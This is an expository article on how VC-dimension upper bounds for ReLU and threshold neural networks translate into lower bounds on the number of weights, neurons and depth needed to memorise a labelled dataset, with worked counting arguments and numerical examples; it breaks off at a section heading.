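# How VC-dimension bounds the size of neural networks that memorise a dataset

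## What it means to memorise or shatter a dataset

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (VC-dimension) of a neural network is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the network can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers, with its weights reset for each pattern. A network cannot memorise every possible labelling of a dataset larger than its VC-dimension. A network that can memorise any n labelled examples therefore needs a number of weights that grows with n. The minimum is about √n for the most common type of network, and higher for networks with few layers.

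### Neurons, weights and architectures

A feedforward neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation function is max(0, x), which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons in the first layer take the input, a point with d coordinates, and those in later layers take the outputs of earlier layers. A single output neuron with no activation function produces a real number, whose sign gives the answer in a yes-or-no task. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) uses this set-up, as does most of the later literature.

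A network has W weights (including biases), U neurons and L layers (including the output layer). Its width w is the number of neurons in each hidden layer (each layer before the output) when these are all equal. If every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, the first layer has w(d + 1) weights, each of the next L − 2 layers has w(w + 1), and the output neuron has w + 1. For a deep network, W is therefore roughly Lw². *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) leaves the output layer out of L, and *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) counts only nonzero weights. Neither choice affects the orders of magnitude that matter here.

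A neural network's architecture specifies how many neurons it has, which layers they are in, and which neurons feed which, but not the values of the weights. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks at Irregularly Spaced Data* (Siegel, 2023) describes an architecture simply as a list of layer widths. Each setting of the weights is a list of W real numbers and determines one function, so an architecture defines a family of functions, and the VC-dimension is a property of that family. People use "the network" for both the architecture and a single function, but the difference matters when asking what a network of a certain size can do.

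### Memorising and shattering

A network memorises n labelled points if some setting of its weights gives the right label at every one of them. A small case shows what this takes. Let the architecture have one input, two hidden neurons and the output neuron, which makes seven weights. Let the hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and let the output neuron compute

y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)·max(0, x) + (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀)·max(0, x − 1).

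At x = 0, 1 and 2 the result is y₀, y₁ and y₂, whatever those three numbers are. The function is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden neuron adds one bend. With n − 1 hidden neurons, the same construction fits any labels at any n points on a line. For n distinct points in d dimensions, one can project them onto a direction along which no two coincide, then proceed as on the line. A number of weights proportional to n is therefore always enough, as Siegel remarks, and the open question has been how far below n one can go.

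The architecture is fixed first, then an adversary supplies the dataset, and the weights are chosen last. Yang and Yang ask how large an architecture must be so that suitable weights exist for every dataset. If one could choose the wiring after seeing the labels, the wiring could encode information about them, and W would no longer measure what the network stores. The definition doesn't require a training algorithm to find the weights. A lower bound on size that holds for the best possible weights also holds for trained ones, but a proof that good weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

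Shattering applies only to binary labels. An architecture shatters a set of n points if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways to label the points positive or negative, some setting of its weights produces that labelling. The list of signs that one setting of the weights produces on the points is called a sign pattern, so an architecture that shatters ten points must produce all 1,024 sign patterns.

The growth function Π(m) measures how close an architecture comes to shattering a set of m points. It is the largest number of distinct sign patterns that the architecture can produce on a single set of m inputs. It never exceeds 2ᵐ, and it equals 2ᵐ exactly when the architecture shatters at least one set of m points. The VC-dimension is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2ᵐ, or infinity if this holds for every m.

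Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, introduced the growth function to determine when the observed frequencies of all events in a class approach their true probabilities simultaneously. The VC-dimension has since become learning theory's standard measure of how many examples a classifier needs. A class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable from a finite sample, in the "probably approximately correct" sense, if and only if its VC-dimension is finite (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*).

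The 1971 paper also shows that the growth function Π(m) either equals 2ᵐ for every m or is at most mᵏ + 1, where k is the first size at which equality fails. Its simplest example is the class of rays on a line, where each ray contains everything up to some point a. On m points, a ray can include none of them, the leftmost, the two leftmost and so on, which makes m + 1 patterns. That gives both possible patterns for one point but only 3 of the 4 for two points, so the VC-dimension is 1, and the count falls further behind 2ᵐ as m grows.

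### One threshold unit in the plane

The smallest network of interest has no hidden layer, only a single output neuron that takes two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the sign of ax₁ + bx₂ + c. Engineers call it a linear threshold unit. Its three weights, a, b and c, define a straight line in the plane, and the unit labels one side positive and the other negative.

The unit shatters any three points that do not lie on a line. Of the eight possible labellings, two give all three points the same sign, and a line that misses the triangle they form can produce either one. The other six give one point a different sign from the other two, and a line can always cut off one corner of a triangle.

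A threshold unit with two inputs cannot shatter any set of four points in the plane. Suppose first that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line. If they form a convex quadrilateral, the unit cannot label the ends of one diagonal positive and the ends of the other negative. A half-plane that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the dividing line. The reverse labelling is impossible for the same reason. If instead one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the unit cannot give that point the opposite label from all three corners. In both cases, two of the 16 labellings are impossible and the other 14 are achievable. If three of the points lie on a line, the unit cannot separate the middle one from the other two. Because the unit can shatter three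 points that are not on a line, its VC-dimension is 3.

A general formula stands behind the 14. For m points in general position in d dimensions, a threshold unit realises exactly

2·[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d)]

labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With m = 4 and d = 2 this is 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proves it by adding the points one at a time. Every labelling that the unit can realise on the old points extends to the new point with at least one sign. It extends with both signs exactly when some separating line passes through the new point, since one can then nudge the line to either side. Three points have 8 realisable labellings, and lines through a fourth point account for 6 of these, so the total is 8 + 6 = 14. In the plane the formula simplifies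 to m² − m + 2. That is 92 patterns for ten points, out of 1,024.

### From VC-dimension to a lower bound on size

Suppose an architecture memorises every labelled dataset of n points. Given any n points, each marked positive or negative, we can represent the marks with two of the permitted labels, say 1 for negative and 2 for positive. By assumption, some weights make the network output exactly those labels. Subtracting 1.5 from the bias of the output neuron makes the output negative where the label was 1 and positive where it was 2, without adding any weights. Since the marking was arbitrary, the architecture shatters the set, and its VC-dimension is at least n.

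Suppose further that someone has proved that no architecture with W weights has a VC-dimension above f(W), for some increasing function f. The two statements together give

n ≤ VC-dimension ≤ f(W), and hence f(W) ≥ n.

Every W with f(W) < n is too small. If f(W) is a constant times W², then W must be at least a constant times √n. Vardi and colleagues state the argument in reverse, saying that if W weights are too few to shatter any set of n points, they are too few to memorise all such sets. The argument also holds with more than two labels, because two of them can serve as 1 and 2.

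An upper bound on the VC-dimension gives a lower bound on network size, because it limits how many points a network with W weights can shatter. A lower bound on the VC-dimension is proved by exhibiting an architecture and a large set that it shatters, and it implies no minimum size for memorisation. It does limit what the VC argument can prove. If some architecture with W weights shatters a set of about W² points, then nobody can improve the upper bound f(W) below that order, so the argument can never prove that W weights are too few for W² points, even if they are.

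### Some set and every set

The deduction above loses information, because an architecture that memorises every dataset of n points shatters every set of n points, while a VC-dimension of at least n only requires it to shatter one. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) draw the same contrast in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*. They use "memorization capacity" for the minimum size a model needs to memorise any dataset of n examples, and note that the VC-dimension concerns only *some* set of inputs.

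A threshold unit with two inputs has VC-dimension 3, but it does not shatter every set of three points. If the three points lie on a line, it can produce only 6 of the 8 labellings, because it cannot give the two outer points one label and the middle point the other. The largest n for which it shatters every set of n distinct points is 2.

For a single unit, all sets in general position have the same count, so this failure seems to be an accident of alignment. But Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, studied networks whose first hidden layer consists of h threshold units, and noted that with only two such units the number of realisable labellings can already differ between sets in general position. He also showed that randomly drawn points have a nonzero probability of falling into an arrangement on which a fully connected network of this kind realises no more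 labellings than a single threshold unit with hd inputs would. If such an arrangement has more than 2(hd + 1) points, the network realises fewer than half of all labellings. When h and d are large, however, the same networks can shatter special sets about log₂ h times this size, and the VC-dimension reflects those sets. These figures do not carry over to ReLU networks, which use max(0, x) instead of threshold units, but a ReLU network could likewise shatter a special set and fail to shatter a smaller, randomly drawn one.

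How far the VC bound understates the number of weights needed to memorise a dataset depends on which datasets are allowed. If any n distinct points are allowed, the bound is far too low. Siegel cites a 1997 theorem by Eduardo Sontag showing that an architecture that shatters every such set has at least (n − 1)/2 weights. The usual remedy is to allow only datasets whose points lie in the unit ball, at least δ apart. The VC bound still holds under this restriction as long as one allowed set exists. Yang and Yang show by comparing volumes that this requires n to be at most (1 + 2/δ)ᵈ. When δ shrinks no faster than a power of n, Vardi and colleagues found that memorising every allowed set takes hardly more weights than shattering one, a result they called surprising.

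All of this assumes the function f, which the number of weights alone does not determine. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give an exercise about a family of classifiers with one weight, θ, that label x positive when sin(θx) is positive. The family's VC-dimension is infinite because, for any n, some θ gives the points 2, 4, 8, …, 2ⁿ any desired labels. This θ can be found by writing the labels as the binary digits of a number z between 0 and 1, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, adding a final digit 1, and setting θ = πz. Multiplying z by 2ⁱ moves its i-th digit to the units place, so sin(2ⁱπz) is positive when that digit is 0 and negative when it is 1.

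A ReLU network with a fixed architecture cannot oscillate without limit as the sine wave does, because its output consists of a bounded number of straight pieces. Siegel shows that with one input the sign of the output can change at most 3·(2w₁)(2w₂)⋯ times, where wᵢ is the width of hidden layer i. For n points on a line, alternating labels require n − 1 sign changes, so the VC-dimension of one-input networks is at most one more than this product. This bound is finite but very loose, at about 9.6 million points for five hidden layers of ten neurons, which have 471 weights in all. A bound polynomial in the number of weights W requires counting the sign patterns themselves.

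## Counting arguments: how many labellings a ReLU network can produce

Unlike the sine family, a ReLU network with W weights cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets. For a fixed input, its output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no neuron switches between on (its total is positive) and off (its total is zero or negative). A given number of low-degree polynomials in W variables can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, so the network can produce only a limited number of labellings.

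### Warren's lemma

Treat the W weights as the coordinates of one point in a W-dimensional weight space. The count rests on a lemma about polynomials on such a space, which Hugh Warren proved in 1968 in a paper on approximation theory. Take M polynomials in W variables, each of degree at most D, with M at least W. For each setting of the variables, note which of the polynomials are positive and which are not. The number K of different sign patterns that arise in this way satisfies

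K ≤ 2·(2eMD/W)^W,

where e is about 2.718. Bartlett and colleagues use the lemma in this form, which is slightly sharper than Warren's own. With W and D fixed, the bound grows like M^W, while the number of conceivable patterns, 2^M, grows exponentially.

With one variable, the bound follows from counting roots. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so M of them have at most MD roots in total. These roots cut the line into at most MD + 1 intervals, and no polynomial changes sign inside an interval. Each interval and each root contributes at most one sign pattern, so there are at most 2MD + 1 patterns.

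With more variables, the set where a polynomial equals zero is a curve or a surface, and these zero sets cut weight space into regions on which every sign is constant. A rough count of the regions recovers the formula. Suppose every region has a corner, where W zero sets meet. There are at most (eM/W)^W ways to choose W polynomials out of M, any W of them have at most D^W isolated common zeros, and about 2^W regions touch each corner. Multiplying these gives (2eMD/W)^W. A full proof must also handle regions without corners.

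Warren's original theorem covers only settings at which no polynomial is exactly zero. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, removes this restriction by shifting the polynomials slightly. Zhang picks one setting of the variables for each pattern and lets a be the smallest of the finitely many positive values at these settings. Subtracting a/2 from every polynomial keeps the positive values positive, makes the zeros negative, and leaves the negative values negative. Every pattern therefore survives as a pattern of strict signs, which Warren's theorem counts.

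The threshold unit with two inputs shows how loose the lemma is. Each input point contributes one polynomial, ax₁ + bx₂ + c, which is linear in the three weights. For 100 points the lemma allows about 11.9 million sign patterns, roughly 1,200 times the 9,902 given by Cover's exact formula. Both numbers are still negligible compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable labellings, which is the comparison that matters for an upper bound on the VC-dimension.

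### Splitting weight space layer by layer

A ReLU network's output is a different polynomial in different parts of weight space, so one application of the lemma is not enough. The seven-weight network from the previous section shows the difficulty. With all its weights written out, its output is

v₀ + v₁·max(0, a₁x + b₁) + v₂·max(0, a₂x + b₂).

At the input x = 3, the totals of the two hidden neurons are 3a₁ + b₁ and 3a₂ + b₂, both linear in the weights. If both are positive, the output is v₀ + v₁(3a₁ + b₁) + v₂(3a₂ + b₂), a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights. If only the first is positive, the last term drops out. The signs of the two totals determine which of four cases holds, and in each case the output is a polynomial of degree at most 2.

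Bartlett and colleagues extend this to any depth. Let wᵢ be the number of neurons in layer i and Tᵢ the number of weights in layers 1 to i, so T_L = W. Fix any m inputs and treat only the weights as variables.

Each first-layer neuron computes one weighted sum for each of the m inputs, which gives m·w₁ linear polynomials in T₁ variables. By Warren's lemma, these polynomials have at most 2·(2e·m·w₁/T₁)^T₁ sign patterns. We divide weight space into parts, one for each pattern. Within a part, each first-layer neuron is either always on or always off at a given input, so its output at that input is either its linear polynomial or zero throughout the part.

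A neuron in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs, so within each part its total is a polynomial of degree 2 in the T₂ weights of the first two layers. There are m·w₂ such totals, so by the lemma each part splits into at most 2·(2e·m·2w₂/T₂)^T₂ smaller ones, within which the second layer's states are constant too. Each further layer multiplies by one more weight, so the degree in layer i is i. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each input is a polynomial of degree L on each part, and applying the lemma once more bounds the number of sign patterns of these m outputs.

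The number of labellings is at most the product of all these factors:

Π(m) ≤ ∏ 2·(2e·m·i·wᵢ/Tᵢ)^Tᵢ, with i running from 1 to L.

For the seven-weight network, w₁ = 2, T₁ = 4, w₂ = 1 and T₂ = 7, so the bound is 2·(em)⁴ · 2·(4em/7)⁷. At m = 83 this is about 2 to the power 82.3, which is less than 2⁸³, so the network cannot shatter 83 points.

For larger networks it helps to merge the factors. Let S = T₁ + T₂ + … + T_L, and let R be the sum of i·wᵢ over all layers. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

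Π(m) ≤ 2^L·(2eRm/S)^S.

If the network shatters m points then Π(m) = 2ᵐ, and taking logarithms gives

m ≤ L + S·log₂(2eRm/S).

The unknown m stands on both sides, but on the right it appears only inside a logarithm, so the left side overtakes the right as m grows. Bartlett and colleagues solve for m and obtain, for any network with more than two neurons,

VC-dimension ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)).

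Each Tᵢ is at most W, so S is at most LW. R is at most LU, and a network has at least as many neurons as layers, so log R is O(log U). The VC-dimension is therefore O(WL log W).

### A network with 91,001 weights

A fully connected network with 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output neuron has L = 10 layers. Each hidden layer has 100 × 101 = 10,100 weights, including biases, and the output neuron has 101, so W = 91,001.

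The running totals Tᵢ are 10,100 for the first layer, 20,200 for the second, and so on up to 90,900 for the ninth and 91,001 for the tenth. Their sum is S = 545,501. The sum of i·wᵢ is R = 100·(1 + 2 + … + 9) + 10 = 4,510. Then 2eR is about 24,519, its logarithm is 14.58, and the second logarithm in the formula is 19.45. The bound is 10 + 545,501 × 19.45, or about 10.6 million points. Solving the inequality for m numerically, instead of using the closed formula, lowers the bound only to about 10.3 million.

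Beyond that size, the achievable labellings quickly become a tiny fraction of all possible labellings. On 20 million points, this architecture can produce at most about 2 to the power 10.8 million of the 2 to the power 20 million possible labellings. Doubling the number of points doubles the exponent of the total but adds only S, about half a million, to the exponent of the upper bound.

The figure of 10.6 million is an upper bound. The network cannot shatter any larger set, but the proof gives no example of a set that it does shatter. The bound comes to more than 116 points per weight, and nothing in the proof suggests that a network of this shape gets near that. The gap is clear for very small networks. *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) shows that a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of w neurons has VC-dimension exactly w + 1. For the seven-weight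 network that is 3, while the layer-by-layer count allows 82. Much of the gap comes from Warren's lemma, as with the threshold unit. The proof also assumes that every part of weight space splits into the maximum number of pieces at every layer, and that no two pieces give the same labelling.

### Why depth enters

Depth raises the bound in two ways. The degree of the polynomials grows with depth, but it sits inside the logarithm, so making a network ten times deeper adds only a few bits per weight. The much larger effect is on the exponent S. The totals of the neurons in layer 7 depend on all the weights of layers 1 to 7, so those weights are all counted again when the proof splits weight space for layer 7. A weight in layer i is counted L − i + 1 times in all. In the example, each first-layer weight counts ten times and each output weight once.

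Bartlett and colleagues call the average, S/W, the effective depth. It is 5.99 for the network above. It is near 1 when most of the weights are close to the output, and of order L when they are close to the input or spread evenly. Their bound can therefore differ by a factor of order L between two networks with the same W and L. The networks they build to show that the factor L is necessary have most of their weights near the input.

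For step-function neurons, which output 1 when their total is positive and 0 otherwise, the repeated counting disappears. Split weight space by the states of the first layer, as before. Within a part, the outputs of the first layer are now constants, zeros and ones, and they no longer vary with the first layer's weights. A second-layer total is then a linear polynomial in the second layer's own weights only. Each weight enters the count once, the exponents add up to W, and every degree is 1. The result is

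VC-dimension ≤ L + W·log₂(4eU·log₂(2eU)),

which is O(W log W) at any depth. For the architecture with 91,001 weights, using step functions instead of ReLU lowers the ceiling from 10.6 million to about 1.5 million. Thomas Cover in 1968, and Eric Baum and David Haussler in 1989, had already proved a bound of this order by other methods.

A step neuron passes one bit per input to later layers, whereas a ReLU neuron that is on passes a real number that still varies with the earlier weights. Later layers can therefore keep using those weights to distinguish inputs.

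With activation functions of higher degree, such as the square of max(0, x), the polynomial degree grows exponentially with depth instead of by one per layer, so its logarithm is proportional to depth and brings in a second factor of L. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) used the layer-by-layer method to prove a bound of O(WL² + WL log W) for all piecewise polynomial activation functions. The later proof removes the WL² term for ReLU. At a fixed number of layers, both bounds reduce to order W log W. Research on other activation functions still relies on the older results. For example, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses bounds of order W² and L²W log W for networks whose neurons compute a power of max(0, x).

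The method fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which has no polynomial pieces. The VC-dimension is still finite, but the best general upper bound cited by Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* is of order W⁴. They knew of no sigmoid networks with a VC-dimension above order W², and they say it is unknown whether the W⁴ bound is tight.

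### Writing the output sign as a formula

An older argument reaches a bound that does not mention depth at all. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, consider any family of classifiers whose answer one can write as a Boolean formula, that is, a combination of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each statement must be a polynomial equation or inequality in the inputs and the weights. If the formula contains s different statements of degree at most D, then

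VC-dimension ≤ 2W·log₂(8eDs).

The proof again counts sign patterns. On m fixed inputs, the s statements become ms polynomials in the weights, and their signs determine all m labels. The number of labellings is therefore at most the number of sign patterns, which a version of Warren's lemma bounds by (8eDms/W)^W. If the family shatters the inputs, this bound must be at least 2ᵐ, and solving for m gives the theorem.

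The seven-weight network needs six statements. Two of them, a₁x + b₁ > 0 and a₂x + b₂ > 0, are true when the corresponding hidden neurons are on. The other four are the conditions for a positive output, one for each combination of hidden states. The formula for a positive output is then "both neurons are off and v₀ > 0, or only the first is on and v₀ + v₁(a₁x + b₁) > 0", and so on for the remaining two cases. Counting x as a variable, the highest degree is 3, in terms such as v₁a₁x. The theorem gives a bound of 14·log₂(8e·3·6), so the network cannot shatter more than 120 points. This bound is weaker than the 82 from the layer-by-layer count, and both are far above the true value of 3.

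For a general ReLU network, Bartlett and colleagues build the formula by taking the neurons in order, so that each one comes after those that feed it. One inequality determines whether the first neuron is on. The second neuron's total may be one polynomial when the first neuron is on and another when it is off, so it needs two inequalities, the third needs four, and so on. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with U, and their degree is at most about U. The theorem takes the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to U, so the VC-dimension is O(WU).

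A network has at least as many weights as neurons, so O(WU) implies O(W²). The O(W²) bound is older, and Bartlett and colleagues describe it as implicit in the 1995 paper. The newer bound is smaller by a factor equal to the typical number of weights per neuron. Zhang gives an explicit version for fully connected ReLU networks, 8W(U + 1), where U counts only the hidden neurons. For the network with 91,001 weights it allows 656 million points, while 8W² would allow 66 billion. The layer-by-layer method allows 10.6 million. Most of the difference arises because Zhang's formula multiplies each weight by all 900 hidden neurons, while the layer-by-layer count multiplies it by at most ten layers and a logarithm.

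In very deep, narrow networks Zhang's bound becomes the smaller of the two, because U is then close to L and his bound has no logarithmic factor. For example, a network with one input and 1,000 hidden layers of two neurons each has 6,001 weights. The layer-by-layer formula allows about 84 million points, while Zhang's bound, before the rounding that produces its factor of 8, allows about 24 million. In general, when L is proportional to W, the layer-by-layer formula gives O(W² log W) and Zhang's bound gives O(W²). For this reason the O(W²) bound of 1995 is the one upper bound that the 2019 theorem does not reproduce.

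Goldberg and Jerrum also bound the VC-dimension of classifiers defined by a program instead of a formula. If the program computes the label from the input and the weights in a polynomial number of steps, counting each exact arithmetic operation on real numbers as one step, the VC-dimension is also polynomial. A ReLU network fits this description, since computing its output takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus one comparison per ReLU unit. The sine family does not, because sine is not one of the permitted operations.

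Zhang's version separates two quantities that W usually combines. If a fixed linear rule generates all of a network's weights from only r free numbers, as happens when many connections share one weight, the bound becomes 8r(U + 1). Here r counts the independent directions in which the weights can move, and U + 1 measures how much computation the network does with them. A ReLU network with a single free number can thus shatter at most 8(U + 1) points, a limit that exceeds one point per free number but is finite for every fixed architecture.

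### When the wiring depends on the labels

All of these counts assume that the architecture is chosen before the labels are known. If the wiring can also depend on the labels, it stores a little additional information.

Suppose that one may place W connections freely among N inputs and neurons. Each connection is determined by its two ends, so there are at most N² choices for it, and at most N^(2W) wirings in all. Let G(m) be the largest number of labellings that any single permitted wiring can produce on m points. All the wirings together produce at most N^(2W)·G(m), and shattering m points therefore requires

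m ≤ 2W·log₂N + log₂G(m).

The choice of wiring adds a term of order W log W, since the number of inputs and neurons, N, is at most proportional to W when each has at least one connection. This term is of no higher order than the bounds for a fixed architecture, except the O(WU) bound when U is smaller than log W. Vardi and colleagues use the same count when they describe a whole network in bits, with 2·log₂U bits for the position of each connection. For a network with 91,001 connections among 1,001 inputs and neurons, each position takes at most 20 bits, and the extra term is about 1.8 million.

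A threshold unit that can use any two of 1,000 inputs, chosen after the labels are known, has VC-dimension at most 28. There are 499,500 pairs of inputs, and for each pair the unit can produce at most m² − m + 2 labellings of m points. The product of these two numbers is less than 2ᵐ at m = 29, so the unit cannot produce every labelling of 29 points. The VC-dimension is 3 if the pair is fixed in advance and 1,001 if the unit can use every input. *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) bounds the VC-dimension of neurons with few non-zero weights in the same way, by multiplying the number of labellings for one choice of inputs by the number of choices.

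One can also avoid counting wirings by finding a single architecture that contains them all. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) does this for all networks with width at most w and depth at most L. A narrower network fits into a wider one if the spare weights are zero. A shallower one fits into a deeper one because two neurons can carry a number x unchanged through a spare layer, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. The containing architecture has at most 13w²L weights, so the layer-by-layer theorem bounds the VC-dimension of the entire family by a constant times w²L²(log w + log L). A fully connected network of width w and depth L has about w²L weights, so its own bound is of the same order. Allowing any architecture within that width and depth therefore raises the bound by at most a constant factor.

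## The lower bounds on weights, neurons and depth that follow

Replacing the VC-dimension with n in each upper bound above and solving for W, U or L gives a minimum size for any architecture that can memorise every labelled dataset of n points. The notation W = Ω(√n) means W is at least some fixed constant times √n once n is large.

### Solving for the number of weights

The Goldberg–Jerrum bound, n ≤ cW² for some constant c, implies W = Ω(√n) for ReLU networks of any depth. For fully connected networks, Zhang's explicit bound gives c = 8, so memorising every labelling of a million points requires at least 354 weights.

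The layer-by-layer bound gives n ≤ c·W·L·log W. Since W also appears inside the logarithm, replacing log W with log n gives a simpler lower bound on W. If W < n, then log W < log n, so W > n/(cL log n). If W ≥ n, W already exceeds this bound. Vardi and colleagues use the result in the form W = Ω(n/(L log n)). For step-function neurons, the same substitution gives W = Ω(n/log n) at any depth. The bound of order WU directly gives WU = Ω(n).

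The last column of the table gives the values of these orders for a million points. It drops all constants and uses base-2 logarithms, so its values show scale and are not proven minimums.

| Network | VC-dimension is at most of order | Lower bound on size | Order at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, any depth | W² | W = Ω(√n) | 1,000 weights |
| ReLU, L layers | WL log W | W = Ω(n/(L log n)) | 25,000 weights for L = 2; 5,000 for L = 10 |
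| Step function, any depth | W log W | W = Ω(n/log n) | 50,000 weights |
| ReLU, U neurons | WU | WU = Ω(n) | weights × neurons = 1,000,000 |

For a specific shape, one can keep the constants. The earlier example had 100 inputs and ten layers. If its nine hidden layers are each 26 units wide, the network has 8,269 weights, and the layer-by-layer formula limits its VC-dimension to about 990,000. At width 27, it has 8,803 weights and the limit is about 1.05 million. A network of this shape therefore needs at least 8,803 weights to memorise every labelling of a million points, compared with the 5,000 in the table.

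The formula of Bartlett and colleagues still holds when the effective depth replaces L, which raises the minimum number of weights for networks with most of their weights near the output. A ten-layer network with an effective depth of 2 needs on the order of 25,000 weights for a million points, as many as a two-layer network.

Solving the same inequality for depth gives L = Ω(n/(W log W)). A million points therefore require a depth of order 8 with 10,000 weights and of order 100 with 1,000 weights. A network must be very deep to come close to the minimum of √n weights. The bound on WU implies that such a network also has at least order √n neurons, so each neuron has only a constant number of weights on average. The memorising network of Vardi and colleagues has this shape, with a width of 12 neurons and a depth of about √n layers. For a million points, the √n bound exceeds the depth-dependent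 one beyond about 50 layers.

Allowing more than two labels slightly raises the lower bound on the number of weights, W. Vardi and colleagues treat each binary digit of a label as a yes-or-no question. If a network can memorise any labels from 1 to C on n points, an added subnetwork with on the order of log n weights can read out any chosen digit. The combined network then shatters a set of about n·log₂C questions. When C is a fixed power of n, this gives W = Ω(√(n log n)). For a million points with 1,024 possible labels, there are ten million questions, and the bound rises from 1,000 weights to about 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

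### How few neurons are enough

A single neuron can have many weights, so bounds on W do not directly give bounds on U. In a network with few inputs and L layers of equal width w, W is roughly Lw² and U is roughly Lw, so WL is roughly U². The upper bound on VC dimension, of order WL log W, then becomes U² log W, so memorising n points requires U = Ω(√(n/log n)). Ignoring constants, this is about 220 neurons for a million points. Yang and Yang state this result for binary labels as a lower bound of order n/log n on w²L².

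In such a network W is about U²/L, so extra depth reduces the number of weights but not the number of neurons. Vardi and colleagues use about √n neurons in a deep network with very narrow layers. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020) recounts that Huang reached order √n neurons in 2003 with only two hidden layers of sigmoids, but needed order n weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie later obtained a similar result for ReLU.

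Networks with unequal layers can manage with fewer neurons. Each neuron can receive at most the d inputs, a bias and the outputs of all earlier neurons, so

W ≤ U(d + 1) + U(U − 1)/2.

If d is no larger than U, the right-hand side is at most 2U². Substituting this into WU = Ω(n) gives U³ = Ω(n), so U = Ω(n^(1/3)), or 100 neurons for a million points. *Memorization Capacity of Neural Networks with Conditional Computation* (Koyuncu, 2023) instead combines W ≤ U² with the W² bound, which gives only U = Ω(n^(1/4)), or 32 neurons for a million points. Koyuncu describes that order as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the bound on WU rules it out.

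A network with a wide front and a long, thin tail can memorise a suitable set of n points with order n^(1/3) neurons. The points are the n = m³ pairs (j, i), with j running from 1 to m² and i from 1 to m. For each j, the labels of (j, 1), …, (j, m) form the binary digits of a number aⱼ between 0 and 1. Two hidden layers of order m neurons each can output aⱼ for every j, because they have order m² weights between them and, by a lemma used by Yang and Yang, can produce any continuous piecewise linear function with order m² bends. A tail of m small blocks then extracts the digits of aⱼ one by one and outputs the i-th.

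The whole network has on the order of m neurons and shatters m³ points, so the exponent 1/3 cannot be improved. With the 12-neuron digit extractor of Bartlett and colleagues, m = 100 needs about 2,100 neurons and 66,000 weights to shatter a million points, which is about 20 times as many neurons as the cube root of the number of points. The equal-width bound does not apply because the wide layers have on the order of U² weights, while the thin tail has on the order of U layers.

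A network of the same shape can memorise every well-separated dataset with few inputs, if 1/δ and C are at most polynomial in n. In Yang and Yang's construction, one part of the network finds the group of S points an input belongs to, and another part searches that group. Their lemmas show that order √(n/S) neurons are enough for the first part if it has only two hidden layers. The second part uses order S log n neurons in narrow layers. Choosing S near n^(1/3) gives a total of order n^(1/3) log n neurons. The lower bound on neurons is therefore tight up to a logarithmic factor for memorisation, as well as for shattering one set.

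The neuron bound is weaker when the input dimension d is large. If d exceeds U, then W can be of order Ud, and WU = Ω(n) gives only U = Ω(√(n/d)). For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 32 neurons. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) describes a construction by Baum (1988) that needs about n/d step-function neurons for points in general position. For each group of d points with the rarer label, it finds a hyperplane that passes through them and no others, and uses two neurons to mark a thin strip around it. In the example this takes about 1,000 neurons, which still have about a million weights in total.

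### Weights stored and weights used

An ordinary network uses every weight on every input, so the √n lower bound on weights also bounds the arithmetic per input. Koyuncu avoids this bound with networks that branch, where the result of one comparison decides which part runs next. The construction repeatedly halves the dataset with hyperplanes until each point is alone. An input then follows a single path of about log₂n splits (20 for a million points) and skips the rest of the network. For inputs of fixed dimension, recalling a label takes on the order of log n operations, and Koyuncu proves that this order is the best possible.

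The whole tree has on the order of n neurons, and Koyuncu leaves open whether √n neurons would suffice. The formula theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum shows that √n weights would not. A program that takes t operations has at most 2ᵗ branches, so one can write its answer as a formula with on the order of 2ᵗ inequalities of degree at most 2ᵗ. The theorem's bound depends on the logarithm of these numbers, so the VC-dimension is at most of order Wt. Memorising n points with O(log n) operations each therefore requires W = Ω(n/log n). For an ordinary network, t is of order W, and the same inequality again gives W = Ω(√n).

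### Why the bound is polynomial

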